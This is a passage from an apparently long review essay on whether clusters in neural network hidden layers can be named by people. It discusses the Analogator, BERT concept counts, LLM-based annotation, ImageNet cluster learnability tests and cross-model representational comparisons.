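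The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which each combination has its own unit and all six clusters are equally far apart. The marked part accounts for 20 per cent of the variation, the target's shape for 40 per cent, and the combination of the two for the remaining 40 per cent. PCA finds five components with 20 per cent of the variation each, so the choice of which two to plot is arbitrary. A plot of two components could look jumbled even though every cluster has an exact description.

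The description "brim marked, round target" is still fairly short. But the 229 real letters don't fall into three named shapes, so "round" might have to be replaced with something like "a low brim that joins a loop with a slanted left side". The copied vector also contains details of the source letter that the network needed for its output at step 1. These details are irrelevant to the answer at step 2, but they may still affect the hidden vectors there, as traces of earlier words did in Elman's network. A cluster could then need a description in three parts, one of them irrelevant to the task.

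### What a plot of the variation could miss

The argument about pixels shows that the layer must represent combinations, but these may account for little of the distance between vectors. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues found that the hidden layers of networks trained to compute several features of the same input tended to represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. They also speculate that the most interesting signals in the brain may be in the components with little variation.

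PCA favours whatever varies most, so this bias alone could make step 1 look clear and step 2 obscure. Brim versus body is a very simple feature, and PCA finds it immediately. The rule for the pixel shared by A and B is a standard example of a complex feature, because no weighted sum of the two separate facts can express it. If the Analogator has the same bias, the clusters at step 2 may mostly reflect something simple, such as the overall size of the target, while the combinations that determine the answer lie in components that people would be unlikely to plot.

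*Representation biases* (Lampinen, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of the gap between how a system's internal patterns look and what it computes. This technique lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, although the patterns in the machine bear no visible relation to the original numbers. Nothing suggests that the Analogator works anything like this, but the example shows that failing to find a pattern in the vectors is poor evidence that the computation is disorderly.

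### How to find out what the clusters are

Blank doesn't report how much of the variation at step 2 comes from the source and how much from the target. His training problems would make this hard to tell, because each target letter appears only about six times, with different sources. But one could run a trained network on all 104,882 pairings of the 458 marked sources (229 letters with two parts each) and the 229 targets. One could then divide the variation into shares for the marked part, the target letter, the irrelevant details of the source, and the combinations of these. If the target letter had by far the largest share, the clusters would mostly be families of letter shapes, and it would make sense to show them to a type designer. A large share for combinations would support the explanation above and mean that the clusters need two-part descriptions. If the irrelevant details of the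 source had the largest share, there might be little point in naming the clusters.

The same data would show whether any later component at step 2 separates brim from body. If one does, the layer has kept the simple distinction from step 1, but that distinction accounts for less of the variation. If none does, the layer may represent the distinction mainly in combination with particular letters.

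Another of Blank's experiments would have been easier to analyse. He shifted the target letters vertically by up to four rows and always used the same standard "a" as the source. Step 1 then has only two possible inputs, one with the brim marked and one with the body marked, so it can pass only two vectors to step 2. All other variation at step 2 must come from the target. Blank reports no clusters for this experiment, but he describes the errors. Midway through training, one network marked a piece of the body that had the same shape as the brim. This error would have been almost impossible with the letters in fixed positions, and it suggests that the network had begun to group strokes by shape, regardless of position. If so, some of its clusters might be easier to describe than those in the original network.

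Interventions could show what a cluster does even if nobody can say what its members share. At step 2 the hidden layer feeds directly into the output, so a researcher could replace the hidden vector with a cluster's centroid and look at the two output pictures. Sharp pictures of a brim and a body would mean that the cluster's members lead to similar answers, and the pictures would serve as a description of the cluster. Blurry pictures would mean that the cluster contains problems with different answers, so knowing the cluster would not be enough to predict what the network does.

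Blank trained 17 networks on the original task but doesn't say which one he analysed or whether the clusters at step 2 also appeared in the others. If they didn't, we would learn little about how networks generally solve the task from describing one network's clusters.

### Learning what a symbol means by watching it

In a chapter comparing the Analogator with other models, Blank describes a way to work out what an unlabelled part of a program stands for. He takes it from Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter's writing on Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters. Suppose Copycat contains a symbol with the uninformative name SIGMA. If SIGMA becomes active in many different problems, always when one item is the successor of another, as B is of A, an observer will eventually conclude that it stands for successorship. The name doesn't affect how the program runs, so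 the observer loses nothing by ignoring it. Blank says that neural networks require exactly this method, because their parts come without labels.

For a cluster at step 2, this would mean looking for what its problems have in common. That is a sensible start, but it is harder than the SIGMA case. Successorship is visible in a single string of letters. In the invented example, someone who looked only at the targets would see round letters land in the "brim marked, round target" cluster about half the time, for no apparent reason. They would have to think of combining the target with the source. SIGMA is also either active or not, while the membership of a cluster depends on where someone cuts the tree. And most people already know what a successor is, so they only have to recognise it.

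Researchers can also use the whole network's behaviour to infer which categories it must have. In *Implicit Analogy-Making*, Blank (1996) does this with a version trained on scenes of three coloured shapes. In the source, the marked object differs from the other two in either shape or colour, and the network has to find the object in the target that differs in the same way. After training on 9,850 problems, it solved all 150 new ones. Blank concludes that it must have learned distinctions based on "self-created 'categories'". In *Behavior-Based Analogy-Making*, Blank (1996) goes further and says that analysis has shown the network can learn abstract concepts such as "differs by shape", but he gives no details of the analysis.

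The network must treat the two kinds of source differently, or it couldn't have solved the problems. It is less certain that the network has an abstract concept. There are only 432 possible sources and 1,080 possible targets, so each source appeared about 23 times in training and each target about nine times. The test problems were almost certainly new pairings of scenes the network had already seen. It could have learned each source's group separately, without any general idea of differing by shape. Leaving some sources out of training would have tested this.

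Blank is more cautious about the last of the family-tree experiments, which used six families with the same structure, including an English and an African one. He trained the network on analogies between each of these two and the other four families, but never between the English and African families. It then got 88.5 per cent of the English–African problems right, where guessing would have given 2.8 per cent. He allows that it may be useful to describe the network as reasoning by transitivity, matching an African to someone in a third family and that person to someone in the English one, but he doubts that anyone could find this reasoning in the activations. One of his own results also counts against transitivity, which should have needed only a single family in between. When he tried that, the network failed to generalise.

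## A thousand clusters in BERT and how many could be named

Blank wrote that the Analogator had clusters he couldn't describe, but not how many. The first large count for a language model came 25 years later, when Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, divided one hidden layer into 1,000 clusters and had people examine 279 of them. The annotators found a common property in 243 (87.1 per cent) and none in the other 36. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is tiny by current standards, and it learned to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. The count is dated, but people named the clusters, whereas most later studies of this kind have relied on a language model to name them.

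### Making and naming the clusters

The text was 250,000 sentences of news from 2018, with about five million word occurrences. Ward's method needs the distance between every pair of activation vectors, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so the researchers had to discard most of the occurrences. They dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words (small fixed sets such as prepositions and pronouns). That left about 210,000 occurrences. They took the vector for each one from the last of BERT's 12 layers and merged clusters until 1,000 remained. An average cluster therefore held about 210 occurrences of at least 21 different words.

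The researchers chose 1,000 clusters by hand, to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones. They had first tried the silhouette score and the elbow method, which uses the bend in a plot of the sum of squares against the number of clusters. Neither gave reliable results.

Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether it was meaningful, which the instructions defined as containing words similar in meaning, grammar or form. If it was, they gave it one or more labels, adding new ones to a shared list. The list grew to 174 labels, of which 152 concerned meaning. One cluster had labels for capitalised words, proper nouns, surnames and German origin.

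The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high because most answers were "yes". Two people who each said "yes" to a random 87 per cent of clusters would agree on about 77 per cent of them (0.87² + 0.13²). Observed agreement was 91.7 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.63, close to the 0.61 that Dalvi and colleagues report. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement.

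However, these figures compare each annotator with the final answer, which the annotators' answers helped determine. On average, an annotator differed from it on about 23 clusters, which is a lot when only 36 were finally judged not meaningful. If the final answer was the majority's, about a quarter of the clusters had one dissenter, any two annotators agreed only 83 per cent of the time, and kappa between them was about 0.25. Different annotators might well have produced a similar percentage but a different list of unnamed clusters.

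### Ready-made labels and descriptions

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing sets of labels. They counted a cluster as a match for a label if at least 90 per cent of its members had that label.

| Label set | What the labels record | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Word class, such as plural noun | 297 |
| Casing | Use of capital letters | 229 |
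| Semantic tags | Type of meaning | 96 |
| CCG supertags | How a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
| Chunking | Type of phrase the word is in | 63 |
| WordNet | Broad classes of meaning, such as food | 39 |
| First word | Position at the start of a sentence | 35 |
| N-grams | Shared sequences of letters | 20 |
| LIWC | Psychological categories, such as emotion | 15 |
| Suffixes | Shared word endings | 5 |

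No set of labels matched a third of the clusters, although people found 87 per cent of their sample meaningful. Much of the difference comes from clusters that are easy to describe but fit no existing label. One consisted of compound words, for which no set had a label. Another mixed singular and plural nouns for food and plants, so neither "singular noun" nor "plural noun" covered 90 per cent of it. Merging the part-of-speech labels into nine broad ones raised the share of clusters matched from 30 to 50 per cent, so a low score can mean only that the labels are too specific.

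A match can also overstate how well a label describes a cluster. One cluster held decimals used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and another held decimals used for money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Both matched the label "cardinal number", but a person would need a narrower name, such as "decimals used as percentages", to tell which cluster a new number belongs to. The two clusters merge with each other in Ward's tree, so "decimals" would be a good name for the pair.

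Some of the annotators' own labels, such as "noun", "verb" and "action", also fit many different clusters, but a cluster with only such a label would still count as meaningful. Nobody checked whether a person could use the labels to sort new words. People saw something in common in 87.1 per cent of the clusters, but the share with a description that distinguishes the members from other words may be much lower.

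A label may also fit the words in a cluster and still misidentify what they share. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper", and the researchers labelled it feminine. They take the cluster as evidence of gender bias, partly because it included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that mentioned no women. But "family and domestic roles" fits the words they quote just as well. Knowing where "Dads" and "butler" fall would help decide between the two labels.

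### How much the 12.9 per cent can tell us

The 279 clusters were a random sample, so the figure implies that about 130 of the 1,000 clusters are unnamed, give or take about 35. This estimate applies only to this set of clusters, and several choices could have made it larger or smaller.

The choice of words probably mattered most. Words that occur between two and ten times in a large sample of news are often names, which is presumably why the labels include ice hockey, Swedish origin and characters from *Game of Thrones*. Groups of names are easy to label for anyone who recognises them. The verb split that nobody could explain in the 2026 clustering of Qwen2.5 involved "is" and "was", which are far too common to fall within this frequency range. But the frequency limit also excluded easy cases, such as clusters of prepositions.

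Where a cluster's nearest relative in the tree was also one of the 1,000, the annotators judged whether the two would form a meaningful group together. They said yes for 142 of 187 pairs. They could find no common property in the other 24 per cent, about twice the share for single clusters. With fewer, larger clusters, the share with no common property they could find would probably have been higher.

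Other layers might also have given a different result. The researchers had people label clusters from only the last layer, because annotation is expensive, but they compared clusters from every layer with the ready-made labels. Matches with shared letter sequences, WordNet and LIWC were more common in the lower layers, while matches with parts of speech and other grammatical labels were more common in the middle and upper layers. The trend was broadly the same in two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet.

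The study also had no control, such as random groups of words or clusters from an untrained BERT, so we don't know how often the annotators would have found a common property in a group that had none.

Dalvi and colleagues show one of the 36 unnamed clusters and leave open the possibility that BERT has learned relations between words that people can't understand. But some of these clusters may be leftovers, because Ward's method has to put every occurrence in a cluster. Others may need a specialist or a two-part description, as the Analogator's clusters probably did. Retraining the model and showing the clusters to more people would help to decide between these explanations.

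The researchers defined a concept as a group of words that is meaningful to people, so the unnamed clusters didn't count as concepts. They then built a dataset by finding almost a million new word occurrences that belonged to the labelled clusters. Assigning each occurrence to the nearest centroid was inaccurate because the clusters were irregular in shape. A trained classifier did better, but its precision on held-out data was only 75 per cent, so they kept just the assignments with the highest confidence scores. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a later survey, follows their definition and treats a concept as a description that people can understand.

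### Cheaper clustering

Memory was the main obstacle to larger counts. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared Ward's method with k-means on versions of BERT fine-tuned, or trained further, on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. On the same 245,000 vectors, 60.2 per cent of the k-means clusters matched a part of speech, against 47.8 per cent for Ward's method. K-means could also process all 906,000 vectors in about 14 gigabytes of memory, while Ward's method needed 450 gigabytes for the 245,000.

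This makes k-means a practical choice, but it doesn't show that k-means finds the model's real groups more accurately. The test doesn't count a clearly separated group in an algorithm's favor if people have no word for it.

K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size. According to *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), which clustered segments of speech to find words, this fits real language poorly, because a few words are very common and most are rare. Methods that merge small groups into larger ones, as Ward's does, recovered the words better. The problem is less serious when researchers have already removed the common words, as they did for the BERT count.

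Hawasly and colleagues also applied k-means to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta that is dozens of times larger than BERT. In layer 20, 27.5 per cent of the clusters matched a part of speech at a threshold of 95 per cent, close to BERT's 30 per cent at a threshold of 90 per cent. When they removed words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times, the share of part-of-speech labels with at least one matching cluster fell from 55.6 to 28.9 per cent. Filtering by frequency can therefore hide much of the structure that people can name.

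More recent work replaces clustering with a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that a network learns, and assigns each activation vector to one entry. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) gives examples from a Qwen model, including a group of baseball players and another of words about clinical drugs and cancer treatment. These examples were selected, so they can't show how many groups an annotator would be unable to name.

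### Language models as annotators

People label clusters slowly, so researchers soon began using language models to name them. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) argue that relying on human annotators limits how much of a model researchers can interpret. They grouped activation vectors by hierarchical clustering, as in the BERT count, and had ChatGPT label the groups. According to Hawasly and colleagues, they found that familiar classes can divide into finer ones, such as adverbs into those of time, manner and place.

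A language model may recognise names or technical terms that human annotators don't know, so it could name some clusters that they couldn't. But it may also tend to find a label for any group of words. Giving it random groups would show how often it does that.

There is some reason to distrust ChatGPT's explanations of clusters. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain how a cluster related to a particular sentence. When the prompt included the model's prediction, ChatGPT explained how the cluster supported that prediction, whether or not it was right. When the prompt left the prediction out and the model had made a mistake, ChatGPT often answered that there was no relationship. A small change in the question can therefore stop it from reporting that it found no pattern. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable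 Language Models* (2026) describes a study with human participants to check whether its concepts, which are built from short tags on pieces of text, mean something to people or are merely fluent.

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, gave the annotating model a way to indicate uncertainty. They used k-means to divide the final layer of CodeBERT, a model trained on programs, into 350 clusters. At the 90 per cent threshold, 328 of them matched a ready-made syntax label. Program code is a very favourable case for such matches, because a parser can assign every token an exact grammatical role. But the matches used only 36 labels, an average of about nine clusters each, so most of the labels can't have distinguished one cluster from another.

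For finer descriptions, Sharma and colleagues had a language model label what the tokens in each cluster do. They reduced 1,724 different labels to 43. One of these, "Unclear Behavioral Role", was given to 21 clusters. They also found clusters that combined familiar things, such as control flow, error handling and identifier use, but matched no single label. An expert preferred GPT-4o's labels for meaning to students' labels in 83.2 per cent of cases. Only one expert made this comparison, and it shows that GPT-4o's labels read better but does not show that they are better for sorting new tokens.

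### Using the clusters to explain predictions

Yu and colleagues wanted to explain individual decisions, such as why a model judged a film review to be positive. They clustered the vectors from the training data, found the words in a new review that had most influenced the decision, and showed people the clusters those words belonged to. In 44 of 50 cases, most annotators said the cluster helped them understand the decision.

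They also tested whether the clusters affect the output. In a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned for each task, they took the final-layer vector that the model uses to make its decision and subtracted the centroid of the most relevant cluster. This changed 44 per cent of decisions about whether a review was positive, 46 per cent about whether a comment was toxic, and 9 per cent about whether one sentence followed from another. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed less than 1 per cent in every case.

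The random vector is a weak control, though. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one that separates positive from negative. In the film-review model, 95 per cent of the clusters consisted mainly of positive or mainly of negative sentences, so their centroids would point towards one answer or the other. Subtracting a centroid may therefore remove the difference between positive and negative rather than anything specific to the cluster. A better control would be the centroid of a different cluster with the same answer. If subtracting that changed just as many decisions, the finer grouping would have had no effect.

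After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, 87 per cent of its final-layer clusters matched a part of speech at the 90 per cent threshold, compared with 30 per cent in the original model. The text and number of clusters also differed, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. As in Nguyen and Kornblith's image experiments, clusters match a human category much better when the task requires the network to distinguish that category from others.

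### A count on newer models

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) made the most recent count, in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025). They took 100,000 token positions from Wikipedia, without removing common words, and clustered the vectors separately at every layer with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the points between those regions unassigned. They found 9,398 clusters in Llama and 11,496 in Qwen, or roughly 300 per layer. Many of these are probably the same groups counted repeatedly, because neighbouring layers are similar.

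A language model then classified each cluster as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. In Llama, 45.7 per cent were semantic, 45.1 per cent syntactic and 9.1 per cent mixed. In Qwen, the shares were 39.8, 53.2 and 7.0 per cent. These add up to 99.9 per cent for Llama and 100 per cent for Qwen, so either the annotating model labelled almost no clusters unclear or the table leaves those clusters out. Mixed clusters became more common in later layers, so fewer clusters there could be described by grammar or meaning alone.

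Newer models may still have unnamed clusters. Deciding that a cluster is "syntactic" is much easier than describing what sets its members apart. When Specht and colleagues asked for names, the instructions required a label of two to six words and gave no option to decline. In the last layer of the original Llama-3.1-8B, at least two clusters received the name "Common English words", which doesn't distinguish them from each other.

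In the typical layer, HDBSCAN also left about 55 per cent of the tokens outside every cluster. Ward's method would have forced those tokens into groups, and annotators might have found many of those groups meaningless. HDBSCAN leaves those tokens out of the count, so its results can't be compared directly with BERT's 12.9 per cent.

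## Image clusters that people can recognise without a name

Annotators judged whether the members of BERT's clusters had something in common, but nobody tested whether the annotators could use what they had seen. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) replaced that judgement with tests that people could pass or fail, one for coherence and one for describability.

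### Coherence and describability as test scores

In the coherence test, the participant sees ten images drawn at random from cluster c, followed by two more in random order. One is another member of the cluster and the other, the distractor, comes from outside it. Coherence is the probability of a correct choice:

coherence(c) = P(participant picks the member, given ten examples from c)

In the describability test, a short description D replaces the ten examples, and the two images to choose between stay the same:

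describability(c, D) = P(participant picks the member, given D)

Guessing scores 50 per cent on either measure. A random group of images would score the same, because nothing would distinguish its other members from outsiders. Participants therefore can't raise the score by imagining a pattern, as BERT's annotators might have done. Describability depends on the description as well as the cluster, so a low score may only mean that the description is poor.

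The clusters came from two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs with 1,000 different labels. Neither network used the labels. SeLa sorted the images into 3,000 clusters as it learned. MoCo learns only activation vectors, which should be close together for similar images, so Laina and colleagues used k-means to group its vectors into 3,000 clusters.

They then measured how well each cluster matched the ImageNet labels. Their measure is also called purity, but it differs from the one Nguyen and Kornblith used, which is the share of the most common label. It is based on entropy, which is zero when every image has the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed:

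purity = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the cluster's images with a given label, the sum runs over all labels, and K is 1,000. For a cluster of eight spaniels and two terriers, H is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50 and log 1,000 is 6.91, so the purity is 0.93. On Nguyen and Kornblith's measure it would be 0.8. The entropy version gives mixed clusters relatively high scores. A cluster divided evenly among 32 labels still has a purity of 0.5.

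For each network, Laina and colleagues picked ten clusters from each of seven purity bands. They made 20 tests per cluster and gave each test to three people, so every percentage below is based on 600 answers. In total, 25,829 people took part in the experiments. The second column of the table gives the number of labels that an evenly divided cluster of the same purity would contain. "Look-alike" means the distractor came from the cluster with the nearest centroid, while in the other columns it was a random image from outside the cluster.

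| Purity | Even mix of how many labels | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description | SeLa, look-alike | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description | MoCo, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 64.7 |
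| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2–4 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 74.8 |

### Recognisable, but compared with what?

Clusters with a purity between 0.4 and 0.8 match no single ImageNet label, yet people who were shown examples chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time. People scored 99 per cent on 20 ordinary ImageNet categories. One cluster of medium purity consisted of babies, but its most common label was "bassinet" because ImageNet has no label for babies. Other clusters grouped dogs by fur colour, surroundings or activity instead of by breed. ImageNet has about 120 labels for dog breeds, so a cluster of assorted dogs on grass has very low purity even though it is easy to name.

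People can get these scores without knowing exactly what a cluster contains. Suppose the cluster is "dogs asleep indoors" and a participant notices only that it contains dogs. About 12 per cent of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, so a random distractor will show something else about 88 per cent of the time. The participant will be right in all of those cases and, by guessing, in half of the rest, or about 94 per cent of the time overall.

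With look-alike distractors, accuracy fell to between 55 and 75 per cent, even for the purest clusters. Laina and colleagues attribute this to the number of clusters, since 3,000 clusters for 1,000 labels will often split one subject into several. Some of these splits are easy to see, such as SeLa's separate clusters for portraits and full-length views of snow leopards, and for indoor and beach volleyball. Other neighbouring clusters showed the same thing as each other, and the boundary between them may be as arbitrary as a k-means boundary through evenly spaced points.

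The test may also have made the boundaries look harder to learn than they are. Participants saw ten members of the cluster but no examples from its neighbour except the distractor, so they had to guess which differences mattered. Showing them ten examples from each cluster would have been a fairer test.

The averages also don't show what share of the 3,000 clusters people would recognise, because taking ten from each band gives a rare kind of cluster the same weight as a common one.

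### When a description beats ten examples

In SeLa's least pure band, people did better with a description (84 per cent) than with examples (72 per cent). Many of these clusters contained blurry or grainy photographs of unrelated things. Someone looking at ten of them will naturally look for a common subject and may not think of picture quality. With the description "low quality photo", they know at once what to look for.

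MoCo's least pure band shows the reverse, with 90 per cent for examples and 78 per cent for descriptions. Of all the clusters in the study, these come closest to being ones that people can recognise but can't put into words. But part of the gap came from the wording. Laina and colleagues also had a program caption every image and chose, for each cluster, the caption most like the others in the cluster and least like those outside it. In this band, the automatic descriptions scored 84 per cent, better than the ones people wrote. With only ten clusters per band, a few odd ones could also account for much of the difference between the two networks.

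In every other band, the scores for examples and descriptions were within three points of each other. The gap was slightly larger for the ordinary ImageNet categories, at 99.0 per cent with examples and 95.6 per cent with the category's name. One of the names, "admiral", was ambiguous because in ImageNet it means a butterfly. So most of the clusters that matched no ImageNet label were about as easy to describe as categories that already had a name.

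The automatic captions were worse when the images in a cluster shared a material or a shape. The captioning program labelled clusters that Laina and colleagues would call "felt material" and "black circle" as "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee". It was trained on captions that mostly mention objects, so it named the most prominent object in each cluster.

A combination of labels can sometimes describe a cluster that no single label describes. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) scores a network by how well a set of labelled concepts predicts which cluster an image belongs to. Networks trained with a clustering method, such as SeLa, generally scored higher. A cluster of blurry photographs would still score badly unless someone had labelled photographs for blur.

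### Whether agreement makes a cluster real

An unnamed group is unlikely to be an accident of one training run if two networks that learned in different ways both form it. Laina and colleagues compared whole clusterings using adjusted mutual information, scaled so that 100 is a perfect match. The clusterings from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, matched each other slightly better (44.0) than either matched the ImageNet labels (40.7 for SeLa and 37.3 for MoCo).

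The result held with 1,000 MoCo clusters, the same number as ImageNet's labels. It did not hold on the adjusted Rand index, a second measure that counts the pairs of images both groupings put together, where SeLa matched ImageNet (8.3) better than it matched the 1,000 MoCo clusters (6.8). The networks' agreement with each other is so close to their agreement with the labels that which is higher depends on the measure.

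The score of 44.0 also doesn't show whether the networks agree about the unnamed clusters, because it covers all 3,000 and much of it could come from clusters that match labels well. Laina and colleagues do show some pairs of similar clusters with low or middling purity, which is better evidence, but they selected these examples. It would help to know how many of the impure clusters in one network have a close match in the other.

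Even a close match could come from the photographs rather than from anything the networks learned. Both networks trained on the same images, and two very different programs might well group the blurry ones together. Clustering the raw pixels, or the vectors of an untrained network, would show how much agreement to expect without learning.

### Comparing networks by their distances

Matching clusters requires someone to choose how many there are. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, avoided that choice by comparing distances. They were answering the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that anyone could say when two networks with different units represent things in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell recorded each network's hidden vectors for the same m inputs, calculated the m(m − 1)/2 distances between those vectors, and correlated the two lists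 of distances. Suppose the distances in one network are 1 between red and yellow, 4 between red and blue, and 5 between yellow and blue. If the corresponding distances in another network are 2, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, however many units each network has.

Researchers trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple from measurements of reflected light. The hidden layers of networks with between three and ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with each other. The average correlation between a network's hidden layer and its inputs was only 0.232, so the networks were not simply preserving the arrangement of the inputs.

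This is good evidence that separate networks can arrive at the same arrangement, but we can learn little from it about unnamed groups, because every network learned the same five colour names. If two networks each grouped the samples of each colour into a tight cluster, and the five clusters were about equally far apart, their correlation would be close to 1 just because both had learned the names.

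The correlation was also much lower, about 0.3, between networks that received different inputs. Some received the light measurements and others received each sample's position in a list sorted by colour, though all were learning the same five names. Laakso and Cottrell blame shorter training, because an earlier experiment had given higher figures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show more generally that a later version of the method, now common in neuroscience, can mislead researchers about the mechanisms that produced the patterns of distances being compared.

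Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that a hidden-layer cluster represents a property that its members share and that is relevant to the network's output. An arbitrary list such as "red or blue or green or yellow" doesn't count as such a property. The clusters known at the time corresponded to familiar properties, such as being a vowel or a consonant in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. Shea concedes that critics could say researchers found familiar properties because they looked only for those, and says the question needs more experiments.

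### What 162 vision models share

A much larger experiment first examined what the networks contained, then asked people about it. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 models and calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in each model. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, so a photograph can belong to a dimension to some degree, unlike a cluster, where membership is all or nothing.

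To see whether a dimension recurs, they paired it with a dimension in each of the other 161 models and averaged how closely the scores matched, after correcting for chance. The result ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean a perfect match in every model. Online participants then looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether the photographs shared a subject, an appearance, both or neither.

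Among the least shared dimensions, 78 per cent were "neither". Among the most shared, 4 per cent were "neither" and 80 per cent had a common subject, with or without a common appearance. A dimension's presence in many networks is therefore a good sign that people will be able to interpret it. Looking for shared dimensions is a poor way to find structure that people have no word for, because so few of them are uninterpretable. The 4 per cent that were "neither" would be worth showing to specialists, since they recur in many models.

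When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, the unshared dimensions mattered just as much as the shared ones for reproducing a model's table of similarities, so they aren't just noise. This doesn't show that they affect the model's answers, which would require intervening on the model itself. But a large part of how each model arranges objects is specific to that model or a few like it, and the people who looked at that part couldn't make sense of most of it.

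Some useful features may also fail a test of agreement between models. Lampinen and colleagues describe a bias towards simple features, so a complex feature could be important in every model and still look different in each. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the 162 models are mostly built for tasks people care about, so the models may agree on human categories partly because people chose what to train them on.

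### Categories with a name but no tight cluster

People can also see a category where a network forms only a loose cluster. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) gave two ImageNet-trained classifiers two sets of images that people group easily but that have no ImageNet label: rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns, and microscope images. For each category, they averaged the activation vectors of 100 images and measured how far individual images were from that average. Rangoli and microscope images were much further from their averages than images of cats, dogs and cars were.

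The classifiers' answers were also scattered for the rangoli and microscope images. The five most common answers covered only 37 to 63 per cent of these images, compared with 89 to 99 per cent of the images of cats, dogs and cars. This fits Nguyen and Kornblith's results, because the classifiers' training did not require them to recognise rangoli or microscope images.

The classifiers could still have a rangoli cluster, because a loose group can be separate from everything else. Ponde and colleagues measured how tightly the images held together, not whether rangoli images were closer to each other than to other pictures. Rangoli images may also vary more than cat images do, in which case any network would spread them out. Training one of the classifiers on rangoli and repeating the measurement would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of variety.

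### Using clusters by number

Some uses of clusters don't require naming them. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately on several layers of a trained network and number the clusters in each. An image that falls into cluster 2 in one layer, 5 in the next and 1 in the last has the path 2→5→1.

To check that paths reflect what a network has learned, the researchers trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs where they had added a red patch to most of the cats and a blue patch to most of the dogs. The network was right 96.5 per cent of the time on similar photographs, but only 54 per cent once the patch colours were random, so it had learned the patches rather than the animals. Two paths accounted for more than 90 per cent of 10,000 images, one with almost all blue patches and the other with almost all red. A third path had a mixture of patch colours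 and nearly equal numbers of cats and dogs.

An investigator could have seen from the numbers alone that the network was dividing the images into two groups. Somebody had to look at the pictures to find out that it was dividing them by patch colour, and in this case they already knew what to look for.

In another experiment, the network sorted photographs of celebrities into four hair colours and "bald". Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second program to predict the network's answer from the path alone. It was right 78 per cent of the time using only the earlier layers, 81 per cent when they added five clusters from the final layer, and about 90 per cent with 15. The 78 per cent figure is more interesting than the others because the final layer produces the answer, so its clusters are bound to reflect it. But that figure is less impressive if the network gave one answer much of the time,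 since always guessing that answer would then also score well.

Prediction doesn't show that the network uses the clusters, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as statistical rather than causal evidence. One path for grey hair contained men in formal suits, and the researchers conclude that clothing very likely guided the decision. They could have tested this by changing the clothes in the photographs and checking whether the network's answer changed.

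Paths were also less stable than the network's answers. When the experimenters shifted photographs by up to 5 per cent and resized them by up to 10 per cent, accuracy was still 92 per cent, but only 78 per cent of the cluster assignments stayed the same. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network's internal workings are drifting. It could equally mean that many images lie near a boundary that k-means drew through a continuous spread of points, so a tiny change moves them across it.

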